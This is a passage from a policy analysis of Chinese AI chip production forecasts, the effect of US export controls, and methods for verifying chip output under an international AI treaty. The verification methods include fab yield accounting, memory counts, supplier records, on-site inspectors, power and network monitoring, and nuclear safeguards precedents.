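| McGuire, December 2025 | All Huawei AI chips | 1 million chips (median case) or 2 million (aggressive case) |
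| Epoch AI, 2026 | All Huawei AI chips | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |
| DIGITIMES, 2026 | High-end cloud AI chips from all Chinese vendors | 2.12 million chips |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Chinese chips' share of China's high-end market | Nearly 90% |

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 unless it could smuggle memory, while Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. Most of the difference comes from the slower memory in the 950PR and from a stockpile that lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. The two forecasts look close for chips made with Chinese HBM alone, with one at 240,000 and the other at 250,000 to 300,000. But a 910C uses eight stacks of HBM and a 950DT uses four, so Epoch AI's forecast assumes only about half as much Chinese memory for nearly the same number of chips.

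McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. Three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 for that year and rejected the figure of 200,000. McGuire may have used the wrong year, since his range resembles SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2026 with Chinese memory alone. He presents 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption for 2025, but SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider a figure close to that likely. The mistake barely affects his main conclusion. In his two cases, Huawei has under 3% and about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate falls between them.

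The Chinese industry looks much larger when measured by number of chips than by computing power. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the world market for high-end cloud AI chips in 2026, measured in units, with Huawei making more than half of the Chinese chips. Epoch AI's figure of less than 4% compares Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's. A Huawei 950 and one of Nvidia's newest chips each count as one unit, but the Nvidia chip is about seven times as powerful.

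Epoch AI's total also leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies about 80% of the computing power produced by Chinese companies, so China's whole industry would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An inspector who watched only Huawei would miss about 220,000 of them.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take 90% of the home market. This claim is the easiest to misread. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected about 50%, so the revision looks like a sudden surge in Chinese production. Readers can check this against Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which reports that TrendForce put the domestic share at 45% in 2025 and now expects shipments of Chinese chips to grow by about 83%.

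If the whole market in 2025 was 100, Chinese chips made up 45 of it, and the forecast growth of 83% would bring them to 82 in 2026. In December, TrendForce expected the market to grow by 60%, to 160, with half of it, or 80, domestic. Assuming TrendForce measured the market the same way both times, its forecast for Chinese chips hardly changed. The forecast domestic share rose because TrendForce stopped expecting many imports, and the implied total for 2026 is about 91, down from 100 in 2025.

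Market data for 2025 have similar problems. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, cites IDC data that put sales in China at about 4 million AI accelerator cards, nearly 41% of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites matching totals from the Chinese site Guancha, but Guancha probably used the same IDC data, so its totals should not count as independent confirmation. IDC later put Nvidia's market share at 34% in the first half of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast of 10% for all foreign suppliers over the year, unless imports collapsed in the second half or the two firms define the market differently.

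### Whether export controls delay self-sufficiency

American controls on chips and chipmaking machines have been in place for more than four years, and people who study them disagree about whether they have slowed or sped up China's progress. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* argues that they sped up the creation of an industry that can manage without American technology. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but TrendForce agrees that trade restrictions sped up China's efforts, and the Korea Herald describes the EUV programme in the same way.

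The claim is plausible because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips, which gives SMIC what James describes as a captive market. SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in mid-2026, and its net profit nearly tripled. Epoch AI adds that Chinese AI companies may improve Huawei's software by using it and reporting its faults, as American companies did for Nvidia.

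Profits are weaker evidence than they appear. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the company's unexpectedly strong third quarter to power-management, memory and controller chips, none of which are AI processors. CXMT's profits come mostly from selling ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage that the controls did not cause. China also wanted to make its own chips long before October 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and its recruitment drive for foreign chip specialists began in 2019. The United States had started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales a year before the drive, so early restrictions may have influenced it, but they cannot explain the 2015 plan.

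The evidence that the controls delayed China is more direct. Three people told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Two of them were familiar with the Shenzhen project, and they had no obvious reason to credit American policy. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM restrictions during trade talks, which it probably would not have done if it thought the restrictions were helping China. They calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make.

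SemiAnalysis favours tighter controls, and it assumes in its comparison that SMIC would have given all its most advanced capacity to Huawei's AI chips. The comparison also measures output rather than self-sufficiency. With free access to foreign suppliers, Huawei would probably have bought Korean memory and Taiwanese dies, made far more chips, and had less reason to develop Chinese replacements. Controls can therefore reduce the number of chips China makes while increasing the share of Chinese components in them.

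The controls have almost certainly delayed parity. They have probably increased the effort that China puts into self-sufficiency, while making each step slower and more expensive. It is uncertain whether China will become self-sufficient earlier or later as a result, because nobody can observe how much it would have invested without them. Badly timed controls may have increased China's effort without slowing its progress much. Patel and colleagues found that Japanese and Dutch restrictions often came six months after American ones or not at all, and Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of machines.

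Even the largest estimate of the delay is too small for verification. SemiAnalysis estimates that the memory shortage would cut Huawei's output to less than a seventeenth of what it could have been. Huawei would still have more than enough chips to breach the 10²⁷ cap, since 300,000 910Cs equal about 240,000 H100s, three times as many as a year-long breach requires.

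## Verification once China makes its own chips

If China makes enough AI chips for a breach from its own dies and memory, no foreign company will have sales records that could be used to count them. But the factories are hardly secret, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now. Even if smaller fabs one day suffice for a breach, they expect those fabs to be easier to find than the data centres that could break the same limit. A government that wanted unrecorded chips would more plausibly underreport a known fab's output. The evidence would then be production logs, test results and employees' memories, all inside the closed state.

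### Counting a fab's output

An inspector can calculate a fab's output of AI chips from four numbers:

chips = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends mostly on the sizes of the wafer and the die. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², allowing for incomplete dies at the edge. Epoch AI gives roughly that size for the dies in Huawei's Ascend 950, a two-die chip with about half the computing power of an H100. A thousand wafers therefore carry about 143,000 dies. If 35% of the dies work, they are enough for about 25,000 chips, or 12,500 H100-equivalents.

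Suppose the fab reports a yield of 25% instead. Its declared output falls to about 8,900 H100-equivalents, leaving 3,600 unrecorded. The wafer count is correct and every declared chip exists, so only the yield is false. An outsider would find it hard to dispute because real yields also change quickly. SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI chips reportedly doubled in a year.

At a 35% yield, the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 43,000 wafers. Small lies about the yield add up over that many:

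| Yield understated by | Hidden per 1,000 wafers (H100-equivalents) | Hidden per 43,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 360 | 15,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 1,800 | 77,000 |
| 10 percentage points | 3,600 | 154,000 |

An understatement of less than 0.7 points would hide 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could exceed a 10²⁵-operation cap in a month. An understatement of just over five points would hide enough to exceed the 10²⁷ cap in a year.

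Inspectors could compare the reported yield with the yields of the fab's other products, since defects spoil large dies more often than small ones by a predictable amount. If 35% of the 400 mm² dies work, about 70% of 137 mm² phone processors from the same line should work too. A false claim of 25% would imply only 62% for the phone processors. Inspectors could detect a lie of ten percentage points this way, but not one of half a point, and the fab could falsify both figures. Yield also depends partly on which dies the chipmaker counts as working, because chipmakers often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower product.

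Inspectors would do better to account for every rejected die than to rely on the reported yield. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to treat broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. If inspectors applied the same rule to bare dies, the fab would have to account for about 93,000 rejects per 1,000 wafers, and it would gain nothing by calling a good die bad. Packaging needs the same rule. If a tenth of 25,000 chips failed in packaging and the plant reported a fifth, it could hide another 1,250 H100-equivalents.

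A manager at SMIC could still log a batch of AI wafers as phone wafers, because the company's advanced lines also make phone processors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips midway through production to see whether they contain required security features. The same sample would also show which design was on the wafer.

Finally, someone has to check how powerful each chip is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies such as SMIC can see much of the design of the chips they make, and that outsiders can infer a chip's performance by taking apart a finished one. A laboratory abroad could do this without China's help if the chip is sold openly.

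### Counting memory instead

Each 950DT, the version of the chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), needs four HBM stacks. A government that wanted to hide computing power equal to 10,000 H100s would need about 20,000 of these chips, which would take 40,000 good dies and 80,000 stacks. Missing parts are easier to notice when they are scarce. The table combines the 35% yield with SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate that there could be enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 chips that year.

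| Part | Needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Chinese supply in 2026 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 800 | 720,000 | 0.1% |
| Good dies for the Ascend 950 | 40,000 | 2.1 million | 1.9% |
| Chinese HBM stacks | 80,000 | 960,000 | 8.3% |

Inspectors would therefore find the gap if they counted memory to within 5%, but not if they counted only dies that accurately. Spare dies are of little use for training without HBM, so inspectors could accept a less accurate count of dies if their count of memory was good. A cheat would also have to coordinate false figures at two companies, because the declared dies and HBM stacks must match at the packaging plant.

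But memory makers can lie about their yields too. If CXMT made the 960,000 stacks at a 30% yield but declared 20%, both within the reported range, it could hide a third of them, enough for 40,000 H100-equivalents. Counting memory is a tighter check only if inspectors count finished stacks and destroy the rejects.

The advantage also shrinks as production grows. By 2028 Chinese HBM could support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and 10,000 would be only 1% of that. Each stack of HBM may also support more computing power. Epoch AI's guess at the specifications of the Ascend 980, due in 2029, implies twice as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as the smaller version of the 950DT.

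A count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would miss Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory and is expected to make up about half of the company's chips in 2026. The 950PR is poorly suited to training, but it could do other work and so free better chips for a secret project. Inspectors would want a rough count of 950PRs and a precise count of all chips with HBM.

### What foreign suppliers would still know

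ASML knows how many lithography machines it has sold to China and how many wafers each can expose in an hour. Analysts can use these figures to calculate the most wafers Chinese fabs could make. But this maximum is far too high to reveal a breach of 800 extra wafers, which is only a thousandth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

Sales of spare parts and materials are better evidence of how heavily a fab uses its machines. The lasers in lithography machines wear out with use, and each exposure needs a fresh coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical whose advanced grades come mostly from Japanese companies. A sustained rise in purchases without a matching rise in declared output would be suspicious. But making phone processors uses the same materials, and a fab can stockpile some of them. This evidence might reveal that a fab was hiding a tenth of its production, but not a thousandth.

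*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell chip-design software, help check that nobody uses their tools to design forbidden chips. The companies might learn of a new design before any fab made it, though not how many copies the fab produced.

The useful records for memory and stacked chips are scattered among smaller toolmakers. Epoch AI lists Besi of the Netherlands, EV Group of Austria and DISCO of Japan among the makers of machines that bond, thin and cut wafers. Most of these machines can be exported without a licence application, so only the sellers know who bought them. Besi publishes its sales in China, which rose from 27% of its total in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Epoch AI treats these figures as a noisy signal, and they don't show which customers are stacking memory for AI chips. EV Group is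 private and publishes no figures.

| Foreign suppliers' knowledge | What it helps to estimate | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines sold | The most wafers that fabs could make | Chinese machines that can print advanced dies in volume |
| Spare parts and servicing | Which machines are running, and how heavily | A ban on servicing, or Chinese parts and engineers |
| Photoresist and other materials | Approximate wafer output | Stockpiles and Chinese substitutes |
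| Bonding and thinning machines | Growth in stacking capacity | Chinese tools, such as Naura's bonding machine |

Foreign suppliers' knowledge of China's chipmaking capacity will fade faster if China equips its new lines with its own machines. If CXMT bought only Chinese machines after 2026, foreign sales records would cover no more than 30% of its HBM capacity by the end of 2028, because SemiAnalysis expects that capacity to more than triple in those two years. That is an extreme case. Chinese memory makers have reportedly stockpiled three years' worth of ASML machines, so lithography records should remain useful until about 2030, and probably longer for advanced logic. Suppliers could lose the knowledge they get from servicing machines much sooner, since a government can order engineers home in a day.

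### Inspectors inside the fabs

Article VI of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty (Scher et al.) would make up for the missing sales records by monitoring chip production. Monitoring would begin at the fabs that make HBM and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. Its executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the treaty.

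The proposed precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, it let each side keep inspectors outside a former missile plant. They could not enter, but they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The same arrangement would work badly at a fab, because the 40,000 dies needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a suitcase. Together they take up about 12 litres and weigh about 29 kg. Inspectors would have to search staff and parcels, or count the dies inside the fab before anyone could carry them out.

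*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes combining guards at a chip fab's exits with instruments on its chipmaking machines and checks on what it buys. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared layout to find rooms that might contain undeclared machines. The paper counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and tentatively considers the system highly reliable.

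If five checks worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a given violation, there would be a 97% chance that at least one caught it. These checks are only partly independent, because a government that expelled the inspectors would disable several at once, although the expulsion would itself warn the other side.

Agencies already monitor on this scale. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals. Avellar and Grunewald write that United Nations inspectors in Iraq watched missile-engine test stands through remote-controlled cameras. That case is an imperfect precedent because Iraq had just lost a war, whereas China would have to accept cameras voluntarily.

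*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now, but warns that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which add destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

The greater obstacle is that inspectors would learn some of a fab's most valuable secrets, including its yield and process settings. While American export controls last, they could also learn which imported parts keep a Chinese production line running, and therefore what Washington could embargo next. Beijing would have good reason to refuse inspections unless the inspectors reported only totals to an international body, or Washington agreed not to tighten the controls.

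Checking that a fab has stopped is much easier than checking how much it makes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm a shutdown. A treaty banning new AI chips would need less access than one limiting them, though inspectors would still have to make sure that fabs making phone processors were not also making AI chips.

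### Measurements outside the chip

Instruments outside a chip can help show what it is doing without cooperation from the company that designed it. This makes them attractive for monitoring Chinese chips, whose built-in features the United States would not trust.

One signal of hidden training is electrical power use. In synchronous training, the usual method, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. Power use is usually less regular during inference, which means running a finished model for users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a passive meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden in a workload declared as inference. A government could respond by training less synchronously or by running dummy calculations to even out power use, but either would lose some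 efficiency.

Researchers have begun to test such tricks. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200's power use, covering 17 open AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses whether a chip is running what its owner declared, which is what an inspector would want to know.

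These experiments are more encouraging than the prediction in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would be difficult to classify workloads by power use against a determined state. But the recordings come from an Nvidia chip. Huawei's Ascend chips will have different electrical patterns, so researchers would have to repeat the measurements on them, preferably in a full data centre.

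Inspectors could also monitor data traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Passive splitters send some of the light in each optical fibre to the taps, which compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which go to a secure facility that checks them without disclosing their contents. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of a secret training run out through the cables.

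Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. A separate gateway device would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the labels on data packets. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. The device would still need testing against a government that controls the building.

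A simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group but outside connections too slow for training across groups. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the owner's code. A group of 128 Ascend 950s has about as much computing power as 65 H100s and would take about 15 months to perform 10²⁴ operations.

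This limit would affect China more than the United States. Nvidia's current systems link 72 chips at full speed, so they would fit within a group of 128. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them, and its Atlas 950 system is designed to connect 8,192. At 40% of peak speed, one such system could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, so inspectors would have good reason to break it up. Chinese negotiators could fairly object that only their country's systems would have to be broken up.

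Power meters, network taps and slower cables work only if someone installs them where the chips are. They can show that declared machines are being used within the rules, and a power meter may reveal extra chips in a declared building, but they cannot find chips that left the fab without being counted.

### Chinese chips that both sides have checked

China could also build security features into its own chips, such as a key that proves the chip's identity or a lock that lets the chip start only with approved software. Because Chinese engineers would design these features, Beijing would no longer have to fear an American backdoor, but Washington would have reason to fear a Chinese one.

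*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes open designs for the security features, so that inspectors could compare them with scans of finished chips, though researchers have yet to make such comparisons work. Inspectors would have to choose the samples themselves, because a fab could make a few unaltered chips for the laboratory and thousands of altered ones for a secret site.

Scher and colleagues still accept a 2024 estimate that chip features able to withstand attack by a competent state would take two to five years to develop. They think protection could be retrofitted in one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are, so this method works only after inspectors have a good count of the chips.

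| Method | What China would have to allow | What it could establish | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in fabs | Access to production lines, test results and exits | How many chips the fabs make | Inspections could begin now, but nobody has tried a full count of an AI chip fab |
| Power meters and network taps | Equipment inside declared data centres | What declared chips are doing | Power experiments on Nvidia chips, and a design for taps |
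| Slower links between chips | Access to cables, and less flexible systems | That separate groups are not training together | Needs small changes to existing technology |
| Jointly checked chips | Open security designs and random samples | Identity of new chips and perhaps their use | Probably years away |

### How nuclear suppliers faced the same problem

Nuclear suppliers have already dealt with buyers that learned to make nuclear technology themselves. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for exports. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India.

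Indian engineers kept building similar reactors. Progress was slow, but several of the new reactors were outside international inspection because there was no foreign supplier to demand it. In 2008 the suppliers relaxed their rules, and India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. The case supports the idea that refusing to sell to a country can delay it while leaving outsiders knowing less about it. It also shows that a buyer with its own industry can get better terms later.

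Pakistan's case shows that suppliers can learn of a programme without stopping it. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for uranium centrifuges and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought components from European firms, often choosing items that export lists did not cover. In 1978 the sale of British inverters, which regulate a centrifuge's speed, became public and Britain tightened its export controls, but Pakistan had already received some. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons 20 years later. Logic dies and memory stacks pose a similar problem today, because each sale can look harmless until someone compares the orders.

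An inventory can have large gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2003, the Japanese government reported that 206 kg of plutonium was missing from the books of the Tokai reprocessing plant after 25 years of operation, about 3% of what the plant should have extracted. A later review attributed most of the discrepancy to waste and radioactive decay and reduced the gap to 59 kg, which is still enough for seven bombs at 8 kg each. Japan is an open country, inspectors had monitored the plant throughout, and there was no evidence of theft. A 3% gap in Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

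Chips should be easier to count than plutonium. Plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant as a liquid, so some of it sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Dies are separate objects, so inspectors can number and test each one and watch the failed ones being destroyed. Their count could be exact if they saw every die. But smuggled dies and secret data centres give off no radiation and leave no radioactive dust for inspectors to detect. And while 8 kg of plutonium will always be roughly enough for one bomb, the number of chips that would count as a breach falls as algorithms improve.

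Nuclear inspections at declared sites have a reassuring record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to, but never did. Inspectors failed at undeclared sites, and learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies. Understating output at a known fab resembles cheating at a declared site, where inspections have worked best. However, the record would not include a diversion that went undetected, and it depends on states having let inspectors in.

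### Agreeing now or later

Scher and colleagues argue for an early agreement partly because supply bottlenecks may loosen with time. Projections of Chinese chip production support this argument. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of a year's production, they would miss about 9,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, 120,000 to 180,000 in 2030. Starting early would also let inspectors check a fab's declarations against foreign records while those records still cover most of its machines and materials.

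Another reason to begin soon is that engineers can put cameras and counters into a new production line far more cheaply than into one already running at full capacity. CXMT is still expanding its HBM lines and building a packaging plant in Shanghai. In the nuclear industry, the International Atomic Energy Agency advises states on how to design plants so that they are easy to inspect.

China could expect better terms in a verification agreement if it waits. As its chip industry grows, a supply cutoff would hurt it less and foreign companies would know less about its chips. But it would stop depending on foreign suppliers before it caught up with Nvidia, which Epoch AI expects to still be far ahead in 2028.

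The MIRI draft gives Beijing another reason to delay. Article VIII would ban research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods. If the ban took effect now, Chinese fabs would be limited to a process with about half the transistor density of TSMC's, and the annual limit on production could also preserve the American lead in the number of chips. A Chinese official might reasonably see the treaty as a way to make China's temporary disadvantage permanent.

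However, the draft would also give China a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment, which it lacks today. Such sales, even between members, would need the consensus of an executive council on which the United States and China both sit. Beijing could therefore block new machines for TSMC and Intel, just as Washington could block them for SMIC. Since American companies plan to add far more computing power than Chinese ones, this veto might be worth more to China than to the United States.

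Waiting is risky for China as well. If Chinese leaders fear that an American company will build a dangerous system, every year without an agreement adds to that danger. An unmonitored Chinese chip industry would make the United States less willing to accept a limit later, or lead it to demand searches that Beijing would find harder to tolerate than counting chips at a few fabs.

The two sides could start monitoring before they agree on a cap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A first chip agreement might monitor only HBM lines and packaging plants in both countries and their allies, without limiting output. China would be more likely to accept it if its plants could keep growing.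 Inspectors would have more chips to count each year without a cap, but because they would start earlier, fewer chips would have left the factory before they arrived.
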